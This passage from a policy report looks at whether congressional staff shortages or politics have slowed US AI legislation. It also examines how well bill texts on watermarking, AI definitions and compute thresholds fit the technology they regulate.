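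The next year, the researchers tested whether the source of the briefing mattered. They divided 81 members of the lower house into three groups. One met with a legislative staffer, one met with a citizen lobbyist who was a disabled veteran, and one got no briefing. The staffer and the lobbyist gave the same information, on four of 16 veterans' bills chosen at random for each legislator. Members cosponsored 27 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, 14 percent of those the lobbyist covered, and 16 percent of those they had no briefing on.

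The staffer had by chance been assigned more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the effect from 10 points to 4. The lobbyist had no measurable effect. Lobbyists also had no measurable effect in three later experiments, in which they emailed members of a Northern legislature about education programs and asked them to support the programs on Twitter. Hardly any legislators did so, whether or not they received the research, so those tests could have missed a small effect.

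These experiments give the clearest evidence that staff change what legislators do, and they suggest that lobbyists' information is a poor substitute for staff information, at least for persuading members who aren't already allies. But cosponsoring a bill shows support for it, and a well-informed legislator should sometimes oppose a bill. Zelizer found that information raised support on average and had the most influence on bills that legislators already leaned toward. The same person gave the staff briefings in both years, and that person's skill or reputation may explain some of the result.

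### Malbin's objection: more staff, more work

Congress hired thousands of aides in the 1960s and 1970s, and the political scientist Michael Malbin thought many of them had made things worse. In *Unelected Representatives* (1980), he argued that ambitious aides look for new bills, hearings and amendments that will bring their members credit. Every new proposal makes work for other offices, so extra staff do not give members more time to think. Members also begin to negotiate through their aides instead of directly, and unelected aides end up making decisions. Later skeptics add that offices spend new money on publicity.

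Kao and Ji's results support part of this argument. Aides have their largest effect on the number of bills introduced and a much smaller one on whether bills leave committee, as one would expect if many of the extra bills went nowhere. But aides also account for about 40 percent of the gap in laws and in effectiveness scores, which give little weight to commemorative bills, so they produce some substantial legislation too.

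Crosson and colleagues' finding that members with larger staffs aren't significantly more effective also seems to support Malbin, but it is partly evidence against him. Effectiveness scores count introductions, so if extra aides mainly produced extra bills, members with larger staffs should score at least a little higher. Staff growth also can't explain the recent rise in bill introductions, because House personal offices still had fewer staff in 2023 than in 2009.

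Committees can borrow experts, known as detailees, from federal agencies. In *Don't Sweat the Details!*, Mills and Selin (2017) expected committees with more legislation to borrow more detailees, but found weak or contradictory support for this in records from 1997 to 2015. Committees borrowed more when more interest groups were active on their subjects, which suggests that they wanted help judging what lobbyists told them.

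The evidence on deliberation is thin but does not favor Malbin. In one of Zelizer's experiments, group discussions among legislators seemed to make support for bills less partisan. Malbin would have wanted such discussions, but nothing in the study suggests that staff crowd them out. Kao and Ji estimate that aides moderate the most extreme offices within each party and add little to the distance between the parties. Nobody appears to have measured whether members with more aides talk to one another less.

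Malbin's worry about unelected influence has more support. On issues that don't divide the parties along the usual left-right line, Kao and Ji attribute about 80 percent of the ideological differences between offices to aides. Members follow their voters on major partisan questions and seem to leave much of the rest to staff. They may also leave parts of AI policy to staff, because neither party has long held a settled position on matters such as testing or incident reporting. An aide who cares about AI, or whoever pays a fellow's salary, could then change a member's position considerably.

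Cutting staff would not necessarily give decisions back to elected members. In the states where legislators had the least time for policy, companies wrote more of the laws. The skeptics' strongest point is that members could spend a bigger allowance with no conditions on more press aides instead of policy work.

### From state laws to AI bills

None of these researchers studied technology bills separately, and the state results apply only partly to Congress. State legislatures differ far more in resources than congressional offices do. Some state legislators have almost no help, and the effect of giving them a few aides is weak evidence of what a ninth aide would add to a Washington office with eight. Hertel-Fernandez's result on time may apply better, because House members in the 2011 survey spent about as much of their time in Washington on constituents and campaigning as on policy.

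Legislatures may also handle complex subjects differently. Hansen and Jansa (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, studied 18 policies and found that legislatures rewrote complex laws more than simple ones. On the complex policies, poor legislatures rewrote the text about as often as rich ones. If AI legislation follows that pattern, a staff shortage will not mainly lead to more copying. It might instead lead to changes that make the borrowed text worse, which word counts can't detect.

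*Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2020) finds that people who were highly effective in a professional state legislature are later more effective in Congress. *Revitalizing Political Leadership*, in Democracy Journal, reports that former members of thinly staffed legislatures do worse in Congress than colleagues with no state experience, and suggests that they learned the wrong lessons. Staff support may not be the cause, because the two kinds of legislature may attract different people. If it is, well-staffed state legislatures that now work on AI are training some of the members who will write federal AI law.

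The House studies are the best guide for Congress, and they suggest that experienced staff help committee chairs most. The chair of Energy and Commerce would probably gain more from a veteran aide than would the hypothetical sponsor of the Model Testing Act, who sits on another committee. Crosson and colleagues found that the benefit of an experienced staff disappears after a member's second term, except for chairs, so a first-term sponsor would gain more than a fourth-term member who is not a chair.

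The House studies measure experience in Congress, but writing AI bills also takes knowledge of AI. An aide with ten years on the Hill knows how to get a bill through a markup but may not know what a test of an AI model can detect. Representative Moran's AI fellow will probably have the opposite strengths. No study has compared the two kinds of expertise. Work by Fong and colleagues suggests why an office may struggle to get both in one person, since technical knowledge is more useful for getting a job elsewhere.

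## What has slowed AI bills in Congress: lack of time, or politics?

Even with the right aide, an office needs a committee chair and party leaders to take up its bill, and they seldom take up AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By early December, Congress had still passed no law on how companies build or test their most capable models. People who want larger staffs say Congress is too busy for a hard subject, while others blame disagreement among the parties, the states, the White House and the industry, which more aides would not settle.

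### How far AI bills get

Congress keeps no official count of AI bills, so totals vary by source. By September 2024, the Brennan Center had counted more than 120 in the 118th Congress (2023–2024). That month the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills in one meeting, and the Senate Commerce Committee had approved a similar batch in July. None of the bills in either batch became law before that Congress ended.

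The pace has been faster in the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) and *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) list the technology bills introduced each month. Counting a House bill and its Senate companion as one, 23 of the June bills and 23 of the July bills mention AI in their title or description. At that pace, members would introduce 276 such bills a year. An aide with five policy areas has about 177 hours a year for the whole subject, and skimming those bills at half an hour each would take 138 of them. June and July may have been unusually busy, but the earlier time budget's estimate of 100 bills a year now looks low.

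| Stage | 118th Congress (2023–24) | 119th Congress (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | More than 120 by September 2024 | At least 46 in June and July 2026 alone |
| Approved by a committee | Nine in one House Science meeting, and a batch in Senate Commerce | 11 in summer 2026 |
| Passed one chamber (examples) | Take It Down Act and DEFIANCE Act, both in the Senate | A bill on AI at the Small Business Administration, in the House |
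| Became law | No major AI bill | Take It Down Act, in May 2025 |

These numbers partly reflect how few bills of any kind become law. Congress enacted 274 of roughly 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, less than 2 percent. At that rate, about two of 120 AI bills would become law. Some sponsors also probably never expected a vote. For example, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's June bill to stop all new data centers took a position that a Republican House was not going to adopt.

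The 11 bills from the summer of 2026 are better evidence, because a committee had already done the work on them. Most of them probably came from one meeting on June 25, when the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills. Most of those would have two science agencies write voluntary guidelines or pay for research and training. One, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would write into law the federal center that evaluates AI models, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same committee had approved four of the ten in September 2024, including a bill to give researchers access to computing power and one to teach AI in schools. The committee's staff did the work on those four twice, and the House did not vote on them either time.

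Congress has made little progress on AI bills since Saxena's count. On September 16 the House passed a bill on what data centers pay for electricity, then left Washington until after the midterm elections. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Any bill still pending in early January will lapse.

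### What each explanation predicts

If lack of time is slowing AI bills, narrow and simple ones should pass, while complex ones should stall or become law unread as part of a must-pass bill. If the cause is politics, even short bills should stall when someone powerful objects.

Whether the main obstacle is time or politics, a short bill with no opponents should pass and a long, disputed one should fail, so those bills don't show which explanation is right. The useful cases are short bills that are disputed and complex bills that the most powerful people want. The table sorts the main AI cases, along with a surveillance extension and a digital currency law that help to distinguish the two explanations.

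| Measure | Length and difficulty | Opposition | Result | Better explained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Short | Very little in Congress | Law in 2025 | Either |
| Ban on state AI laws | Two pages in a bill of about 1,000 | States, and senators of both parties | House passed it, Senate removed it | Time in the House, politics in the Senate |
| Limits on chip sales to China, 2025 | Short | Nvidia and the White House | Senate passed it, negotiators dropped it | Politics |
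| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act | 269 pages, then a narrower bill | Safety groups, labor, parts of the industry | No floor vote before the election | Mostly politics |
| House Science bills, June 2026 | Mostly simple | Little in public | No floor vote by mid-September | Neither, unless leaders' priorities count as politics |
| Three-week surveillance extension, 2026 | Changes one date | Most of the House | Failed | Politics |
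| GENIUS Act on digital currency | Technical | Some Democrats | Law in 2025 | Politics |

The surveillance case comes closest to separating politics from lack of time, because the bill took no time to understand. A law that let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants was about to expire in June 2026. Senate negotiators were close to a three-year deal when President Trump named an acting intelligence director whom Democrats distrusted. The House then voted down a three-week extension, 218–198, and the law lapsed, as Lau and colleagues recount.

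The GENIUS Act shows that Congress can pass a technical bill quickly when the bill has political support. It regulates stablecoins, digital tokens that companies promise to redeem for dollars, and members had to understand reserve requirements, bankruptcy priority and overlapping regulators. The president signed it in July 2025, less than six months after sponsors introduced the first version. The White House wanted it by August, the cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and enough Democrats agreed. Congress had no more staff for that bill than for AI bills, but the banking committees have long experience regulating money, and no committee has comparable experience regulating AI.

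### Take It Down: a law almost nobody opposed

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. It also requires websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The House passed it 409–2 in April 2025.

The law fits the time explanation well. It is short and deals with a harm that any member can picture. Its definition of a fake depends on whether a reasonable person would mistake the image for a real one, so aides did not need to know how AI models generate images.

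The Take It Down Act took 11 months and two Congresses to become law. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it that December without objection. Party leaders then put it into a year-end spending bill of more than 1,500 pages, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked it. The sponsors had to start over in January with nearly the same text and the same backers, though Melania Trump, by then First Lady, also campaigned for it.

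The DEFIANCE Act, a similar bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them. The Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. A short text and wide support were evidently not enough to get it through the House. Take It Down also had a backer whom House leaders did not want to disappoint, which suggests that high-level attention matters at least as much as simplicity.

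Civil liberties groups had warned that the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline would push companies to delete lawful images without checking them. Few members of Congress took up that argument, which helped the bill pass quickly. A fast vote is therefore better evidence that members agreed than that they had time to study the details.

### The moratorium that one member missed

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to their budget bill. The ban took up about two pages of the roughly 1,000-page bill, which the House passed 215–214 on May 22. In early June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote, "Full transparency, I did not know about this section," and said she would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill that day unless the leaders had found another vote.

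The best evidence for the lack-of-time explanation is Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene's vote for the 2025 budget bill, because she later said she had not known it contained a ten-year ban on state AI laws. At five minutes a page, an aide would need ten minutes to read the ban closely and more than 80 hours to read the whole bill. But the Energy and Commerce Committee had published the ban's text 11 days before the vote, and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it. An office with one person following AI would probably have known. Greene's office either had nobody doing that or did not pass the news on.

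Greene's account is limited evidence because it comes from one member, and a member who regrets an unpopular vote has a reason to claim ignorance. Most House Republicans had plenty of other reasons to vote for the president's tax bill, and many would have done so even if they had known about the ban.

Politics decided the ban's fate. Senate rules let the majority pass a budget bill without the usual 60 votes, but only if each provision has a real effect on the budget, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Republican governors objected to losing their states' laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI imitation, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* describes the vote as a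 rejection of broad preemption. That is fair, but the margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the ban was sure to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain from voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In late 2025 House leaders looked for a way to add it to the defense bill but failed. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz looking on (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would preempt state ones and, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026), asked Congress to pass the law by the end of the year.

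### Chips and the defense bill

Export controls on AI chips fit the time explanation in one respect, since their sponsors have repeatedly tried to attach them to the annual defense bill, which few members read in full. But whether the controls passed has depended on who opposed them.

In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The idea was simple, but Nvidia lobbied against it, White House officials asked Congress to drop it, and the final bill left it out. House and Senate negotiators settled that text in private, so no member had to vote against the provision. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

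A scandal reopened the question a year later. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive resigned and then returned amid reports about a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A House committee also released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. Members of both parties began pushing for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill, which Congress had not finished by early December. Congress's staff had not grown in that time, but leaders cared more about the issue and siding with Nvidia had become politically riskier, as one would expect from Jones and Baumgartner's account of attention.

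In July 2026 the House passed its version of the defense bill, 216–212, with whistleblower protections and a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a single-purpose bill on a similar subject, got no vote before the election, even though the Hugging Face break-in had made it timely. The Pentagon program was part of a must-pass bill, and it placed no requirements on private companies. The first difference points to lack of time as the explanation and the second to politics, but the two bills alone can't show which mattered more.

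### A 269-page draft and the preemption bargain

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of a general AI law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other House members joined them, making three from each party. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. The draft's strictest rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits twice a year, and report serious incidents to federal regulators. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations.

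In exchange, the draft would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would still apply. This was much less than the ten-year ban demanded in 2025. Lori Trahan's office argued that frontier safety rules in California, New York and Illinois would become federal ones, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

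The narrower version still drew opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic representative who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that federal law should set minimum standards that states can build on, and that the draft would instead keep states from going further. His group began running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft was public, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the work on catastrophic risks but opposed preempting state laws in exchange. Industry and labor groups raised other objections.

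Supporters of preempting state AI laws argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that a company facing 50 sets of development rules may end up following the strictest or spending its safety budget on lawyers. They add that Congress is the proper body to decide matters of national security. Republicans and the White House want to preempt state laws, and most Democrats want binding duties on developers, so the two sides could trade. But each fears that its own concession will outlast what it gets in return. A preemption clause takes effect at once, while audits depend on an agency that a later president could neglect.

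In July the same members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill with the rules for frontier developers. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the larger draft. Its duties increase with developer size, and the sponsors present it as one national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A revised version followed in November.

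If length had been the main obstacle, the narrower bill should have moved faster. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and it was still with them in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). This is an imperfect test, because the sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, just before the August recess, and the House met for only a short stretch of September. But the narrower bill kept the disputed part, the national standard, and dropped the sections that might have won support from members who care more about schools or workers.

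The larger draft would also have extended a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. Some members had already been holding up a long-term renewal of that law because they object to the federal cybersecurity agency. Each section a sponsor adds gives members more to read and may create another opponent, so a long bill can fail over political disputes that a short one would avoid.

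### Who decides what gets a vote

In mid-September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had put the risk of human extinction in the news, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson did not delay it, and McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that the House went home early and would not return until after the election.

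A shortage of floor time can't explain that decision. Under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes per bill, the 11 bills that had cleared committee would have taken a little over seven hours, and uncontroversial bills usually take much less. On June 23 the House had passed a bill on the Small Business Administration's use of AI by voice vote. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* describes help for small businesses as the only area where AI legislation was moving. The House still schedules minor bills in December, and its *Text of Bills for the Week of Dec. 7, 2026* includes one on a veterans' clinic in Las Cruces and another on mental health in aviation.

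It is harder to say why leaders did not spend seven hours on the AI bills. They may have been saving popular bills to win votes for a larger package that included preemption. They may have thought voluntary guidelines would look weak to voters worried about extinction. Or perhaps no one on the leadership staff pushed for the bills. That would be a shortage of attention, but among the few people who plan the floor schedule, so giving every member an AI specialist would not fix it.

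House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. The bill must first have been in committee for 30 legislative days, roughly the days on which the House meets, so a bill introduced in late July could hardly have qualified before the House left in September.

AI bills fared no better in the Senate. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing a bill to require a kill switch for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Attempts to fast-track two safety bills failed because a single objection can stop a quick vote.

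The White House has given Republican leaders little reason to schedule a vote. Trump asked for a federal law in March, but his administration has since relied on voluntary measures. On September 19 he pledged not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and on September 29 the heads of six companies promised internal controls and outside audits in an accord with the administration. A Republican chair who spent scarce committee time on mandatory audits would have risked a quarrel with the president over a bill that he might not sign. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure with a plausible path before the election, and as relatively toothless.

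The calendar is less of an obstacle when a president and both parties' leaders want a bill. On December 1, weeks before the end of the session, Congress sent Trump a bill to speed up permits for construction projects, an issue members had fought over for years. The White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) celebrates the law and is a poor guide to its merits, but the vote shows that Congress can pass a large, disputed bill in a crowded session.

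### How conflict and haste feed each other

The cases come mostly from news coverage, which focuses on political fights. A bill that dies because an aide never got around to calling the drafting office doesn't get reported. Most of the 46 AI bills from June and July have no known opponent or schedule, and some may be waiting only for staff. The cases therefore make politics look somewhat more important than it is, though the bills most likely to become important laws are also the ones that get covered.

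Political conflict also causes some of the time pressure. Supporters of the 2025 ban on state AI laws put it in a budget bill because, given the dispute over preemption, it could not have won 60 votes in the Senate on its own. The bill was long and moved quickly, so Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene's office had too little time to find the ban.

Haste can then make the conflict worse. Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (July 2025) noted that the budget bill had dominated recent months and that the Senate Commerce Committee had yet to take up two bills on children's online safety. By then Cruz, the committee's chair, had fallen out with Blackburn, who sponsored one of them. The overloaded calendar had already delayed the bills, and the quarrel threatened to delay them further.

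Delay also makes agreement harder, even if Congress uses the time to learn the subject. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, which favors limited government, told a panel that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing laws that a federal one would have to displace. Illinois enacted a safety law for the largest developers in July 2026, and California added laws on independent AI evaluators and on automated firing in September. Each new law gives a governor, an attorney general and advocates something to defend.

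Better staff could still narrow some disputes. Much of the argument over the June draft concerns which state laws "specifically" regulate the development of a model. Trahan's office published examples, such as a California law that makes developers post summaries of their training data, while safety groups feared that the clause would reach much further. An aide with legal and technical training could go through the state laws and find out which fears are justified. Few offices have anyone who can do that in the time available, so members tend to follow whichever group they already trust. Some disagreement would remain, because a member who wants states to be free to regulate further will not accept a ceiling, however clear its wording.

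The next Congress will be a better test of whether lack of time or politics has slowed AI bills, because Democrats will control both chambers while staff numbers stay about the same. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects the result to upend Republican plans for preemption. Binding rules on developers would still need the votes of at least four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. If committees approve AI rules quickly in 2027 and the bills then fail for lack of those votes, the shortage of aides will have been the smaller problem. If Democratic chairs agree on what they want but still take until 2028 to produce a text, the case for more staff will look stronger.

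## How well do AI bills fit the technology they regulate?

Committees that take up AI in 2027 will probably borrow wording from the hundreds of AI bills that members have introduced since 2023. Some of that wording fits the technology badly because it requires labels that software cannot always attach or excludes systems the sponsor probably wanted to cover. Researchers have begun to check the bills' wording, most thoroughly on AI watermarks.

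### What the watermarking bills ask for

A watermark is a pattern in AI-generated content that shows where it came from. Some are visible, like a logo on a picture. For a hidden watermark in text, the model slightly favors certain words as it writes, and a detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. Developers can also record a file's origin in its metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file.

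*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 legislative documents with what watermarking techniques can do. A search of bill trackers and official websites for terms such as "watermark" and "deepfakes," covering January 2022 to January 2025, found ten federal bills, 32 state bills from 18 states, and the European Union's AI Act. Seven of the 43 became law, none of them federal. Two researchers labeled what each document required, with an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

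| What the documents require | Number of the 43 |
|---|---|
| People who use AI must label the content | 26 |
| Developers must mark what their models produce | 14 |
| Agencies must develop standards | 10 |
| Nobody may remove a mark | 7 |

All 14 documents that put the duty to mark output on developers apply it to the models' output in general, with no exception for output that cannot hold a mark. Only two of the 14 mention how to detect a hidden mark. Only ten of the 43 documents mention durability, or how well a mark survives editing, and none mentions any other technical property.

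H.R. 3831, a House bill from 2023, is an extreme example. It would have required "any output generated by artificial intelligence" to include the sentence "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence." The bill did not specify where or how the sentence should appear. A chatbot could easily add it to an essay, though a reader could easily delete it. In a computer program, the sentence would cause an error unless the model formatted it as a comment. A one-word answer would come with a 69-character notice, and an audio clip would need someone to speak the sentence or a screen to show it.

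A hidden watermark would avoid the clutter, but it cannot mark every output either, because it works only where the model can choose between words. A model asked for a single vowel, an example from Fábrega and colleagues, has five possible answers, which can carry at most 2.3 bits of information, while a model asked for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick* has one correct answer, which can carry none. A time stamp accurate to the minute needs about 19 bits even if the reader already knows the year. Computer scientists therefore promise a watermark only when the output is long and varied enough to hold one, and a bill could adopt the same condition in one sentence.

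The researchers see a similar conflict in S. 942, a California law from 2024 that requires hidden disclosures to include the date and time of creation, because text watermarks typically hold only a few bits. But the law requires these disclosures only in images, video and audio, which have more room, and it lets the mark link to a web page with the details, so its drafters seem to have known how little a mark can hold.

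Six bills require marks to be as durable as is "technically feasible." Fábrega and colleagues object that this standard changes as the technology does and does not specify which kind of damage a mark must survive. An image watermark may survive cropping but not compression, or the reverse. The most durable visible mark would cover the whole picture. These problems make it hard for a developer to comply, though the phrase also keeps a bill from demanding the impossible. The researchers accept that courts are unlikely to require durability at any cost.

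The bans on removing watermarks could do more harm, because compressing an image or tidying the spaces in a document can destroy a watermark by accident, and researchers test watermarks by trying to remove them. Ohio's bill reduces this risk by punishing only people who mean to hide that AI made the content.

Most of the 43 documents are bills that lapsed at the end of a legislative session. Had they advanced, a committee might have fixed their flaws before a vote. So the study is better evidence of what sponsors introduce than of what legislatures would enact.

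### Copied text

Offices can avoid some drafting mistakes by borrowing text that others have tested. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* measured some of this borrowing. For that study, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected 1,804 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, of which 240 were federal.

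Researchers compared the bills with three templates. One reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from ALEC, a group of companies and state legislators. A program split each text into sentences and scored how closely the bill's sentences matched the template's, allowing for added and deleted words. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

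Five federal bills, about 2 percent of the total, closely matched the Lawyers' Committee template, and none matched the other two. The share among state bills was no higher. Copying from these three sources is evidently rare, but the study did not count how often federal bills copy from one another or from existing law, which is probably more common. It also shortened the longest bills to the passages around AI terms, so it may have missed some matches.

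A resemblance between a bill and a template does not show who copied whom. Four of the 12 federal and state bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee template date from 2023, and the committee released the template only that December. The template's drafters may have borrowed from existing bills.

The closest federal match to the template is the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2024 and the ACLU endorsed. The bill follows the template almost sentence by sentence but omits a part on data security. Pham and colleagues found that three of the bill's definitions are circular. "Personal data" excludes "de-identified data," whose definition relies on "process," whose definition refers back to personal data. Deleting one phrase would fix this. The circularity probably came from the template, since the bill follows it so closely.

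Circular definitions in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older law on credit reports and background checks, have caused more trouble. A document is a "consumer report" only if it comes from a "consumer reporting agency," and a company is such an agency only if it gathers information in order to supply consumer reports. Data brokers have used this to argue that parts of the law do not apply to them. A sponsor who copied both definitions into a bill on AI hiring tools would give the makers of those tools the same argument.

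Other copying is sensible. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill, defines "state" to include Washington, D.C., and five territories. An aide who copies that definition avoids covering only the 50 states, a mistake the House's drafting lawyers have seen in AI-written text. The AI Civil Rights Act and the privacy bill define data processing in nearly the same words. If both became law, companies could use one set of procedures, and a court that had interpreted one definition would have a guide to the other.

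Sponsors also copy their own earlier bills. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (Lenhart, 2023) lists the Online Privacy Act, which was reintroduced with no major changes related to generative AI. A general privacy rule may not need such changes, but a definition of AI is more likely to become outdated. Copying a definition can also spread its problems, because an office that borrows the wording may not know which systems the original drafters had in mind.

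### What counts as AI

Congress has put several definitions of AI into law, but none is widely accepted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) traces later definitions to a few earlier ones, including those in a 2018 defense act and a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

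Many federal bills refer to the definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. § 9401, which comes from a 2020 law. It covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans define. The wording is nearly identical to the OECD's 2019 definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the OECD added "content" to its list of things an AI system can produce, but the US statute still has the older list.

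The statutory definition of AI refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions, so a company that makes an image generator could argue that a picture is none of these. The company might lose, since these models work by making predictions, but a sponsor who wants to regulate fake images would not want to depend on that. The COPIED Act, a 2024 Senate bill on labeling AI content, uses the statutory definition but also covers content that "algorithms, including artificial intelligence" have wholly generated or significantly modified. An image generator therefore falls under the bill whether or not it counts as AI. But ordinary photo editing also uses algorithms, so the bill relies on the words "significantly modified" to exclude it.

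Definitions can also cover too much. Seventeen of the watermarking documents apply to content that AI has changed in any way. Taken literally, they would require a label on an email with AI-corrected spelling or on most phone photos, because phone cameras use AI to adjust brightness. Another six documents in that study do not define AI. The study also included six agency papers.

A bill can also leave a gap by excluding a type of data. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, report that the American Privacy Rights Act explicitly excludes audio data, although some programs can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. The exclusion may be deliberate, since a bill that treated all recordings as sensitive data would also cover voicemails.

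### Which models a bill covers

A bill about the most dangerous models has to separate them from the rest. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would set up a testing program at the Energy Department. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions, multiplications and other calculations). A company with 10,000 chips, each doing a quadrillion (10^15) useful operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that threshold.

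The computing-power threshold is useful to drafters because a developer can estimate before training starts how much computing power it will use, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Models trained with more computing power have also generally been more capable. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the sponsors set the threshold high to exclude routine commercial AI.

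But the threshold misses some capable models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model, which competed with leading American models, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Even if every chip had always run at its peak of about 2 quadrillion operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with far less computing power.

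The bill might also cover more than its sponsors intended. It applies to a system that "was trained using" the stated amount of computing power. A small company that adapts a large, freely available model for its own use adds very little computing power, but the finished system has taken more than 10^26 operations to train in total. The definition is unclear about whether the earlier operations count. If they do, thousands of small companies could need federal approval.

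S. 2938 also appears to copy its threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Both use the words "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The definition in S. 2938 omits this lower threshold. The bill's sponsors may have dropped it on purpose or may not have noticed what it was for.

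The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan instead uses a developer's yearly revenue to decide who faces its strictest rules. Revenue is easier to audit than computing power, and a revenue threshold spares small companies. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so a laboratory with rich investors and few customers could build a very powerful model and avoid those rules.

Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models will cross 10^26, and as training methods improve, a growing number of dangerous ones may stay below it. S. 2938 lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which requires votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature. Even a technical update would therefore have to compete with other legislation for floor time.

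### Detail in the law, or power for an agency

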